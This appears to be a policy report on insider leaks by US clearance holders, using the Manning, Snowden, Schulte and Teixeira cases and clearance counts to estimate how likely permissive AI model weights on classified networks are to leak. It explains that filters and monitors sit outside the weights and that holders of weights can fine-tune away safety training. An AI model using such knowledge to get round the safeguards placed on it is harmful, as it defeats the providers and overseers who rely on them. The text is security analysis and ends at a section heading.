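# Insider leak rates among people with security clearances, and what they imply for AI model weights

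## Model weights, security clearances and the argument from past leaks

An insider leak is the unauthorized release of protected information by someone who had legitimate access to it. The United States grants such access through security clearances. About 4.2 million people were eligible in October 2019, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). A handful of cleared people have copied classified files in bulk and made them public. The best known are Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira.

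The same government is now bringing commercial AI models onto its classified networks. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for that purpose. The leak record suggests an inference about these models, and in particular about their weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. In its simplest form it runs:

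1. Very large populations of cleared people leak.
2. AI companies are giving such populations permissive models, meaning versions that refuse fewer requests than the public ones do.
3. Therefore the weights of a permissive model will leak.

The argument is right that even if each person is unlikely to leak, the chance that someone will approaches certainty given enough people and enough years, and that one successful copy is enough. But its conclusion also depends on three unstated assumptions.

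The argument from past leaks makes three assumptions. The first is that the leak rate is known. Four famous cases don't establish a rate, which requires counting all comparable leaks and dividing by the number of people who had the opportunity. The second is that the people who use a model resemble the people who are able to take it. Manning and Snowden could open the documents they leaked, and someone who can open a document can usually copy it, whereas a person can use an AI model every day for years without ever having access to its weights. The third is that weights leave a network the way documents do. A damaging document can be a single page. In a study of how to protect weights, the policy research organization RAND (2024) estimated that those of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) ran to terabytes.

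### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as running large amounts of data through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. RAND uses "weights" for all the numbers learned in training, including biases, which are constants the network adds along the way. A weight file contains no list of rules and no readable pages, so a thief learns nothing from it until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, whereas a stolen cable can be read as soon as it is opened.

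Once a stolen model is running, the thief has nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the network before training begins. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and it is small enough to memorize. An attacker might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

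A company cannot recall a copy of its model's weights that somebody else holds. When it runs the model on its own machines, it can close an abusive account or repair a flaw for every user at once, but it can do neither for that copy. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will still find it if anyone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations that a responsible release might include.

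A stolen file starts out with one holder, so investigators who reach that person quickly enough may still contain it, which is impossible after publication. A stolen model's advantage also shrinks with time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so a thief's advantage over people who download a free model may be short-lived, though it may still last long enough to do harm.

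People can use a model without holding its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access. At the restricted end, people reach the model only through a particular application, such as a chat window. Further along, they can send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and then have the provider adjust the model for them on the provider's servers. People can download the weights only at the levels beyond these. At every earlier level, the user sends text to a machine that somebody else controls and gets text back.

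Access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, appears to be quite restricted, at least for some users. One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the platform offered no API access.

Theft of model weights depends on copy access, the technical ability to read and duplicate the weight files. Very few people need it. RAND notes that an AI company's systems use the weights constantly, but most of those uses do not require flexible read access to the whole file, so the company can put an interface in front of it that resists copying. A user without copy access can still train a second model to imitate the first model's answers, a technique known as distillation. The second model may be useful, but distillation does not copy the original weights.

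### Refusals inside and outside the file

A refusal is a model's declining of a request. Developers produce refusals in two places, and a thief acquires only one of them.

Some refusals come from training. Human raters score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also write prompts designed to trick the model into harmful answers and train it to handle them properly, which is called adversarial training. Both methods change the weights, so a copy of the weights keeps the tendency to refuse. Other refusals come from separate software, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or monitors that flag suspicious use. This software runs on the provider's machines, so someone who copies only the weights doesn't get it.

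Refusals trained into a model also do little to stop a skilled person who has the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that people with the weights can undo earlier safety training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to reverse. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data from the start can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defences after training, though it sometimes reduces useful abilities.

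How much a "permissive" model adds to the danger of a leak depends on how the company made it permissive. If the company gives the government its ordinary weights and only switches off some filters, the file is the same one that runs the public service, so a thief would gain nothing more by stealing the government's copy than by stealing the company's. If the company instead trains a version to refuse less, whoever obtains the stolen weights is spared the work of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model, so the saving is modest for a capable group. It would matter more for the many people who, as Bengio and colleagues observe, lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards themselves. In either case, most of the danger in a leaked model comes from what it can do, and its permissiveness adds a smaller amount.

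A permissive contract determines what a customer may do with a model, but does not by itself change the model's weights. According to Vincent, the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic fell out over such terms because the Pentagon wanted models available for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

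### Clearances, networks and Impact Levels

The US government classifies sensitive information at three main levels, which in ascending order are confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level but does not by itself give them access. ODNI distinguishes people who are "in access", whom the government has investigated, approved and briefed into classified information, from people who are approved but have no actual access, such as personnel supporting the military who might need it at short notice. The cleared population includes both groups and totalled 4.2 million in October 2019, of whom about 2.9 million were in access.

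The need-to-know rule limits people with access to classified information to the material their jobs require, even within their clearance level. How strictly the rule holds in practice depends on the computer system. A network that lets every top-secret user search every top-secret folder does not enforce it.

Classified material is kept on networks separate from the public internet. The military's main network for secret material is SIPRNet, while JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. For cloud computing, the Defense Department also has its own scale, the Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2016), a security guide, defines them by the sensitivity of the data and the damage that losing control of it would cause. The scale once had six levels, but the department merged levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring ones without renumbering the rest, leaving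 levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The level titles in DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) follow the same scheme.

| Impact Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs little or no control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as health records or export-controlled technical data |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
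| 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| 7 | Not part of the published scale; in use for systems above secret |

Press accounts of the May 2026 agreements disagree about what level 7 means. Breaking Defense (2026) called it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while the German broadcaster DW reported that levels 6 and 7 both handle information up to secret. Breaking Defense is probably right, because level 6 already covers information up to secret and a level 7 with the same limit would be redundant. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), a companion guide for the military's own cloud customers, also explicitly leaves missions above secret to other policies.

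The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most here because it separates unclassified from classified information. At level 6, the cloud provider must use dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. GenAI.mil falls below that boundary. It opened with a special version of Google's Gemini that is approved for level 5, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The 1.3 million people whom the War Department counted as users are therefore not a cleared population in the relevant sense. Many of them no doubt hold clearances, but controlled unclassified information does not require one, and using GenAI.mil does not give anyone access to classified documents or model weights.

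### Rates, and what counts as a leak

A base rate is how often something happens in a whole population. The number of leaks depends on how many people have access and how long they have it, so the natural unit is the person-year, which is one person holding access for one year.

An invented example shows how the sums work. An agency keeps 10,000 people in access for five years, and two of them leak. That is two leaks in 50,000 person-years, or 4 per 100,000. Now let the agency acquire an AI model, and let 100 engineers have copy access to the weights for three years. They accumulate 300 person-years, and at the agency's rate the expected number of leaks is

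300 × 4/100,000 = 0.012,

a chance of about 1.2 percent. Someone who counted a million users of the model over the same three years would get 3 million person-years and 120 expected leaks. The rate is identical in both calculations. The whole difference between "very unlikely" and "inevitable" comes from deciding whose years to count.

The rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events. The exact Poisson interval, the standard 95 percent interval for rare events, runs from about 0.5 to 14 per 100,000 person-years (own arithmetic). The choice of denominator also matters, though less. On ODNI's 2019 counts, dividing by the whole cleared population instead of only the people in access would lower any leak rate by about 30 percent (own arithmetic). A base rate for everyone with a clearance also may not apply to 100 engineers, who differ from the average clearance holder in their work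 and in how closely their employer watches them.

The leak rate also depends on which kinds of event are counted. In a mass disclosure, one insider releases a large body of classified material that becomes public. People who cite Manning or Snowden usually have this kind in mind, and for a model it would mean weights that anyone can download. Espionage is the secret delivery of material to a foreign state, as when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow. A state that obtained weights this way would have every reason to keep them secret, so the developer might never learn of the loss and the public would gain no new access to the model. Hoarders take material home and keep it, for reasons that can be hard to establish later. Their copies may go no further, but they are outside the original protections, where a burglar or hacker can find them. Negligence exposes material without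 anyone intending to take it, as when an administrator leaves a storage server open or sends a file to the wrong system.

Mass disclosure, espionage, hoarding and carelessness can all put weights in the wrong hands, but they should be counted separately because their causes differ. Knowing why someone spied helps little in estimating how often people leak to the public, and a careless administrator has no motive at all. Because mass disclosures are public, a tally drawn from news reports and court records will include nearly all of them, but an unknown share of the other three.

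## How Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira removed classified material

People who argue from past leaks usually cite four cases. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden took hundreds of thousands of documents, Joshua Schulte took the CIA's hacking software, and Jack Teixeira posted a few hundred documents to a chat group. These cases are a bad sample for estimating a leak rate, since people remember them because they succeeded. They are better evidence of what access a mass disclosure requires, which helps show whether people in comparable jobs would have access to a weight file.

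### Chelsea Manning

Manning was a 22-year-old private first class and intelligence analyst when the Army sent her to Iraq in October 2009, to Contingency Operating Station Hammer, east of Baghdad. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, describes 14-hour shifts in a windowless secure room, where she sifted local intelligence reports and worked with databases to make nearby military operations safer. She held a top secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that requires separate approval beyond the clearance.

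In mid-February 2010, Manning began copying whole archives onto writable CDs, which she had carried into the secure room disguised as music. She sent the files in bursts until May to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents and promised its sources anonymity. She sent more than 700,000 documents in total, including Army field logs from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, files on the Guantanamo Bay detention facility, and a video of an Army helicopter firing on people on the ground in 2007. Herbig counts about 150,000 State Department cables in that total, though the usual figure is about 250,000.

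Manning needed no special privileges on the network to do this. Herbig calls information security at the base "lackadaisical". With little supervision, Manning installed prohibited software that helped her search for files, including some that she was not authorized to see. The base received its classified material over SIPRNet, so analysts at any post could have attempted something similar if they had an account on that network, a drive that could write discs and an inattentive supervisor.

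Manning had mixed motives. She had found corruption in the local Iraqi police, but her Army supervisor had no interest in doing anything about it. The helicopter video shocked her, and she wanted the world to see it. A boyfriend had introduced her to Boston's hacker culture, which held that information should be free. She was also in serious distress over her gender identity, in a military that then forbade open discussion of sexual orientation. Herbig rejects Manning's claim to be a whistleblower because Manning had no specific misconduct in mind. That criticism is hard to apply to the video, which shows a particular incident in which two Reuters journalists and about 12 Iraqi civilians died. It is fairer when applied to the cables, because nobody could have read them all in three months.

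WikiLeaks published the video on April 5, 2010, about seven weeks after the bulk copying began. The Army arrested Manning on May 26, another seven weeks later, after a hacker she trusted turned her in. She had described the leak to him online. The Army's monitoring had not caught her.

A court-martial convicted Manning in July 2013 on 17 of the 22 charges as brought and on amended versions of four others. It acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted most of her remaining sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May, seven years after her arrest. More generally, Herbig criticizes the officers above Manning, who had dealt with her outbursts one at a time, overlooked the pattern, and sent her to Iraq despite their qualms because they badly needed analysts.

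### Edward Snowden

Most of what the public knows about Snowden's methods comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), whose declassified version has long redactions. According to the committee, his career began in 2005, when a University of Maryland research centre sponsored him for a top secret clearance and employed him at its reception desk. He joined the CIA in 2006 as an entry-level communications technician. Over about six months, his supervisor at an overseas post recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour. In 2009 he left for a contractor that ran computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Dell soon bought the contractor.

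When the NSA checked Snowden's name in the agencies' shared clearance database, it found no warning. An entry appeared soon afterwards, but the NSA did not learn of it. The CIA refused Snowden access because of that entry when Dell tried to place him on a CIA contract in 2010. Dell found him work that needed no clearance, and by early 2012 he was working on NSA systems again, this time in Hawaii.

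Snowden worked as a systems administrator, and part of his job was moving large numbers of files between servers. The committee dates his unauthorized copying to July 12, 2012. He first used bulk-download tools that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators. He then used his privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, which gave him access to material that his own account did not. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned. The committee redacted most of its account of how the files left the building, but its complaints about the NSA's controls indicate that he used removable media. It wanted the agency to disable removable media for staff who did not need it, and to require two people for any transfer that used it.

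Snowden's job also helped hide his copying. His duties already involved large transfers, so the first stage set off no alert for unusual network traffic. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most people's and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his work, and the matter seems to have ended there.

In late March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign cyber operations. The new job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk lacked the computer setup he had been using to remove them. So he went back after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away. In May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave for medical reasons, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3, the first working day after his leave ran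 out, and reported him to NSA security on June 5. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first story that day. Snowden named himself as the source four days later.

According to the committee's dates, nearly eleven months passed between Snowden's first mass download and the first news story. When his absence from work alerted his employer, the documents had already been abroad for about two weeks.

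According to the committee, Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from an internal NSA network and from JWICS, the top-secret network. emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a national-security blog's critical reading of the committee's report, says that a fifth of the documents were blank. That is about right if one adds the 374,000 blank files he downloaded to the 1.5 million (own arithmetic), but the committee had already excluded the blank files from its figure. By August 2016 news outlets had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the material, or fewer than 1,500 files (own arithmetic). Snowden says he has never shared the full set with anyone.

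Snowden's motive is still in dispute. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) describes him as a disgruntled employee whose managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he started downloading classified material. The reprimand followed an email argument over a faulty software update. Snowden has said he acted because of mass surveillance, and that his breaking point was James Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013, when Clapper was Director of National Intelligence.

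The committee adopted the report unanimously, so its hostility to Snowden was not partisan, but the evidence was second-hand. Committee staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, relying instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. An essay in Common Dreams (2016) called the public summary "aggressively dishonest". The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) pointed out that the full version, released three months later, contained evidence against the summary's claims about his injuries and schooling. Snowden denies the committee's allegation that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow.

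One of these disputes affects the timeline. Snowden has said that the July 2012 downloads were part of moving documents from Maryland to Hawaii, as emptywheel noted. The explanation isn't absurd, since the committee's own description of his job includes moving files in bulk. But whatever he was doing in July, he had evidently decided to leak something by early December 2012, when he wrote to Greenwald under a pseudonym asking for a secure way to send documents. That is a problem for his account that the breaking point was Clapper's testimony, which came three months later.

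Russia granted him asylum in August 2013 and citizenship in 2022. He has never stood trial.

### Joshua Schulte

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it held hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and began publishing material about them under the name Vault 7. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material in the spring of 2016. The public can read parts of the report because it became evidence in a court case about the stolen tools, and Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

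The released pages do not name the employee, but he was Joshua Schulte, whom CPO Magazine describes as a CIA software engineer. He held a top secret clearance and worked on the tools. Prosecutors told the court that he had also been an administrator on the development network and had secretly kept privileges his managers thought they had revoked.

The center's engineers wrote and stored their software on the network, called DevLAN. The task force found that users shared administrator-level passwords, that old data stayed available to them indefinitely, and that there were no effective controls on removable media. The center had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so users could reach far more than their own projects, and it had no system to monitor what they did. DevLAN nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The released pages do not include the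 number of DevLAN users, but because users shared passwords, more people would have had administrator powers than held the job of administrator.

The task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken because of the missing logs. It estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. WikiLeaks released nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget. By October 2017, these included descriptions of 35 tools, along with user guides and a limited amount of source code.

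The finished tools may never have left DevLAN, which held the final versions in what the task force called the Gold folder. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, because it was better protected, because WikiLeaks had been releasing older versions even though newer and easier ones were in Gold, and because a folder of several terabytes was harder to export. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the upper estimate of the theft, since a person who could remove 34 terabytes would have had little trouble removing several. If size did protect the Gold folder, the amount stolen was probably well below 34 terabytes.

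The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The task force said that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and nobody had published the material, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same would be true of most data on the agency's specialized systems. This is the most direct official explanation of why published leaks undercount stolen material.

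Federal agents searched Schulte's apartment in March 2017, the month of the first release, and the authorities publicly identified him as the suspect in 2018. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* recounts that the jury at his first trial could not agree on the most serious charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his convictions for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

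Prosecutors said Schulte stole the material for revenge. He had feuded with a colleague, believed his managers had taken the colleague's side, and resented losing control of parts of the network. He pleaded not guilty, so there is no confession to check this account against. The task force faulted the CIA for failing to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about "a person or persons" with access, and for poor communication between its medical, personnel and security offices.

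### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in September 2019 and served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. His title was Cyber Defense Operations Journeyman. In practice he maintained and repaired other people's classified workstations, and he received a top secret clearance with SCI access for that job in 2021, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts).

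In about January 2022, Teixeira started sharing classified information on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. At first he typed it out, and later he posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all with their classification markings still visible. He found the material by running hundreds of searches on a secure workstation at the base, on subjects unrelated to his job repairing computers, and he carried documents out of the secure facility. Some of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine, including troop movements on a particular date.

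Teixeira posted the documents to a private, invitation-only Discord server, and they reached the public because other people passed them on. They spread widely on Twitter and other social networks, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. This happened in the spring of 2023, more than a year after his first posts. According to the FBI's affidavit for his arrest, investigators interviewed a member of the Discord group and obtained account records from Discord. They arrested him in April, when he was 21. By then he had destroyed his devices, deleted accounts and urged his online acquaintances to do the same.

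Neither prosecutors nor the defense presented Teixeira as a spy, and prosecutors did not claim he had a political purpose. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that Teixeira had been trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years that November. Before the sentencing, he agreed to settle separate military charges, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. His court-martial in March 2025 ended with a dishonorable discharge.

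His supervisors had seen part of it. They saw him reading classified intelligence he had no reason to read and warned him twice, once to stop taking notes on it and once to stop his "deep dives" into it, but he continued. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take the action his behaviour required, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost their positions, including command positions, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the military newspaper, the Air Force said that members of the unit had known of his "intelligence-seeking activities", but that investigators had no evidence his superiors knew of any disclosures. If his supervisors had properly reported him at that stage, he might have lost his access well before the documents spread,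 though not before his first posts if the warnings came after January 2022.

### The cases compared

All four held top secret clearances. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the dates given above, and Snowden's uses the House committee's starting date, which is disputed.

| | Manning | Snowden | Schulte | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army intelligence analyst | NSA contractor: systems administrator, later analyst | CIA software engineer with administrator powers | Air National Guard computer support |
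| Material | Over 700,000 documents | About 1.5 million documents | 180 GB to 34 TB from a software development network | Hundreds of documents |
| Usable software | No | Not the focus | Yes, but probably not the finished versions | No |
| General route | Writable CDs, then upload | Removable media | Copied from a network without effective media controls | Retyped text, then images of documents |
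| Outside own duties | Partly | Yes | Unclear, because engineers could see one another's work | Yes |
| Main motive | Exposing the conduct of the wars | Exposing surveillance (his account); grievance (the committee's) | Revenge on managers (prosecutors' account) | Impressing online friends |
| First copying to public exposure | About 7 weeks | Nearly 11 months | About a year | Over a year |
| How it came to light | Publication, then a confidant's report | Absence from work and publication | Publication | Spread on social media |
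| Outcome | 35 years, commuted; released after 7 | Charged; lives in Russia | 40 years | 15 years |

### Which features matter for model weights

Snowden is the clearest example of an insider whose technical job gave him both access and cover. Schulte comes close, since he wrote software on a network where administrator powers were loosely controlled. Teixeira's case is less relevant, although he also worked in computer support. He found his documents by searching for them at a workstation, as an analyst with the same clearance could have done, and the public account of his case does not mention him using administrator powers. Manning was an ordinary user of intelligence.

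People who can copy model weights do work that resembles Snowden's or Schulte's. They install systems, move files between servers and repair what breaks. An officer who asks a model to summarize reports is closer to Manning. Manning's kind of access yielded documents, but with a model it would yield only answers. Snowden's and Schulte's cases are therefore precedents for stealing weights, and perhaps the only two of the four.

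That shrinks the group of potential thieves, but it doesn't reduce the risk in proportion. Administrators are a small part of the cleared population, so if they account for half of the famous cases, each may be much more likely to leak than the average clearance holder. If, hypothetically, administrators made up 5 percent of those with access and committed half of the mass disclosures, their rate per person would be 19 times everyone else's (own arithmetic). Two cases are far too few to establish such a ratio, but they are enough to make it unsafe to apply the leak rate for all cleared people unchanged to a team of engineers.

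Schulte's theft is the closest of the four to a theft of weights because only he went after software that somebody else could run, but it is a more ambiguous precedent than its reputation suggests. He took working material from an extremely sensitive network, and the CIA did not notice for a year. Yet by the agency's best judgment, WikiLeaks never received the finished tools, partly because the folder holding them was large and better guarded. Frontier weights, which RAND estimates at terabytes, would be similar in size to that folder. The guides and fragments of source code had news value without the finished tools. A leaked manual for running a model would be embarrassing, but nobody could run the model without the weights.

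The need-to-know rule failed in at least three of the cases, and it would be of limited help in protecting model weights. Supervisors warned Teixeira because his searches were clearly unrelated to his job of fixing computers, whereas Snowden's transfers looked like part of his work. An engineer who loads a model onto a classified server has a legitimate reason to handle the entire file, so a rule against looking at other people's material would not stop that engineer from making an unauthorized copy. This makes Snowden's case the more worrying precedent. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer and limiting who could use removable media might have caught him, and both controls apply whether or not the person's work is legitimate.

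No internal monitoring system stopped any of the four before their material became public. People around them noticed things, including an overfull drive in Hawaii and a computer technician in Massachusetts taking notes on intelligence, but nobody investigated far enough to discover the leak. These cases can't show how often agencies catch insiders in time, because anyone security officers stopped at the door would not be in the sample. Looking only at leakers also makes the warning signs seem more predictive than they are. Many employees argue with managers, have a bad year or read more than they need to, and almost none of them leak.

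Of these leakers' motives, the wish to expose wrongdoing in the public interest applies least to model weights, though it drove at least one and arguably two of the largest leaks. Manning and Snowden both said they wanted the public to know what the government was doing. Someone with that aim inside an AI program would more likely take documents about how the agency used the model, since a file of numbers reveals no misconduct to a journalist. Manning's belief that information should be free would apply to weights quite directly. A grievance such as the one prosecutors attributed to Schulte doesn't require the stolen material to reveal anything, because the loss itself does the damage. Status among friends could also be enough, as it was for Teixeira, and secret weights might be a considerable prize in the right chat group.

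The accounts give the least detail about how many other people could have done the same. The House committee complained in 2016 that the NSA had still not effectively reduced its number of privileged users, but the declassified report does not include that number. The released pages of the CIA's report do not include a count of the engineers on DevLAN. The comparison group might be everyone with a similar SIPRNet account for Manning, but only the people in a few offices in one building for Schulte. Calculating a leak rate for administrators requires these figures. Without them, the only available denominators are the much larger totals of people who hold clearances or are in access.

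## How often cleared people leak

The US government has published good figures for the number of people with clearances, but leaks are much harder to count. For roughly the same years, the total is four under one reasonable definition and about 600 under another.

### The number of cleared people

Nobody had a reliable count of people with clearances before 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated 3.2 million in 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009, though the later figure left out some intelligence employees. Congress then ordered an annual count, and the 2009 estimate turned out to be too low by nearly half, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has spent years obtaining government data on secrecy.

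ODNI produces the official counts by combining three clearance databases and removing duplicates. The table draws on ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* and *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2019), and on the 2019 report already cited. The figures for 2011 and 2015 come from the federation's summaries of other ODNI reports.

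| October 1 | Cleared population (millions) | In access (millions) | Cleared for top secret (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.86 | – | – |
| 2012 | 4.92 | 3.12 | 1.41 |
| 2013 | 5.15 | 3.09 | 1.53 |
| 2015 | 4.25 | – | 1.36 |
| 2016 | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.33 |
| 2017 | 4.03 | 2.83 | 1.31 |
| 2018 | 4.07 | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| 2019 | 4.24 | 2.95 | 1.38 |

Much of the fall in the cleared population after 2013 was probably due to changes in record-keeping. ODNI attributed most of the 2015 decrease to the Defense Department's clean-up of its records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The number of cleared people with access to classified information fell by only 8 percent between 2013 and 2016, while the whole cleared population fell by 21 percent (own arithmetic).

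Most of the people who are cleared but not in access hold lower-level clearances. In 2019, 90 percent of those cleared for top secret were in access, compared with 59 percent of those cleared only for secret or confidential (calculated from ODNI's figures).

Adding up the number of cleared people in each year from 2010, when Manning leaked, to 2023, when Teixeira's leak was exposed, gives about 62 million person-years (own arithmetic). The sum uses the 2011 count for 2010 and the 2019 count for 2020 to 2023. For 2014 it uses about 4.5 million, because the federation reported a 12.3 percent drop from the 2013 peak. Since five of the fourteen yearly figures are guesses, a rounded total of 60 million is precise enough.

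### Mass disclosures

Four mass disclosures became public in that period: Manning's in 2010, Snowden's in 2013, Schulte's in 2017 and Teixeira's in 2023. The rate is therefore

4 ÷ 60,000,000 = 6.7 per 100 million person-years,

or about 7 (own arithmetic). That is one mass disclosure for every 15 million years that people spent holding clearances.

Four is a small count, and chance could easily have made it two or eight. A 95 percent Poisson interval for the long-run average over such a period runs from 1.1 to 10.2 disclosures. If the average were 1.1, four or more disclosures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 10.2, four or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing these limits by 60 million person-years gives a rate of roughly 2 to 17 disclosures per 100 million person-years (own arithmetic).

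At the central rate of about 7 per 100 million cleared people a year, a cleared population of 4.2 million would produce an average of 0.28 mass disclosures a year. That implies about a one in four chance of at least one in a given year, and a 94 percent chance over ten years (own arithmetic). Across the rate's uncertainty interval, the yearly chance ranges from 7 percent to about half. Even with that uncertainty, the estimates clearly support the first premise of the argument from past leaks, that very large cleared populations leak.

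The rate is higher when the count is limited to narrower groups of cleared people. People in access accumulated about 42 million person-years over the same period, if the gaps in the table are filled from neighbouring years, so the rate is about 10 per 100 million person-years (interval 3 to 24). All four leakers held top secret clearances. People cleared for top secret accumulated about 19.5 million person-years, so their rate is about 21 per 100 million (interval 6 to 53). For people both cleared for top secret and in access, the rate is about 24 per 100 million, or roughly one mass disclosure per 4 million person-years. The calculations in this paragraph are this report's own.

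The top secret denominator is a poor match for Manning. SIPRNet carries secret material, so a colleague with only a secret clearance could probably have taken many of the same files. Leaving such people out of the denominator while counting Manning in the numerator overstates the rate. The top secret denominator is the more sensible choice for the other three.

### Prosecutions and convictions

A court has examined the facts behind each conviction, but a count of convictions leaves out Snowden, who has never stood trial, and depends heavily on whom the government decides to charge.

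Prosecution totals are easier to find than conviction totals, and they set an upper limit on convictions. The Obama administration brought at least eight leak cases, more than all previous administrations combined, according to The Washington Times (2017). The government had prosecuted eight more people by the end of Trump's first term, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Wanted Record 334 Leaks Criminally Investigated*. Sixteen prosecutions over about 54 million person-years in 2009–2020 give a rate of about 30 per 100 million person-years, with an interval of 17 to 48 (own arithmetic).

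The government had become more willing to prosecute leakers, so the Obama figure is not good evidence that more people leaked in those eight years than in all the decades before. The government has remained willing to prosecute. In May 2026 Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, called prosecuting leakers "a priority for this administration", according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. Gosztola (2026), in *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves*, lists three people whom the current administration has charged under the Espionage Act over alleged leaks to the press: Courtney Williams, Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman.

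Two of those three had technical jobs. Perez-Lugones was a system engineer and IT specialist for a contractor and had a top secret clearance. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* alleges that he printed or copied classified reports between October 2025 and January 2026 and passed the information to a reporter, who used it in at least five articles. Brinksman worked on systems integration for a contractor that served the CIA. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) alleges that he went far outside his duties to obtain secrets and gave them to a romantic partner who intended to publish them.

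Neither case, as publicly alleged, involves a mass disclosure. Both are consistent with the suspicion, raised by Snowden's and Schulte's cases, that technical staff leak at a higher rate than other cleared staff, but two cases that prosecutors chose to bring aren't enough to establish it.

### Herbig's 209 offenders

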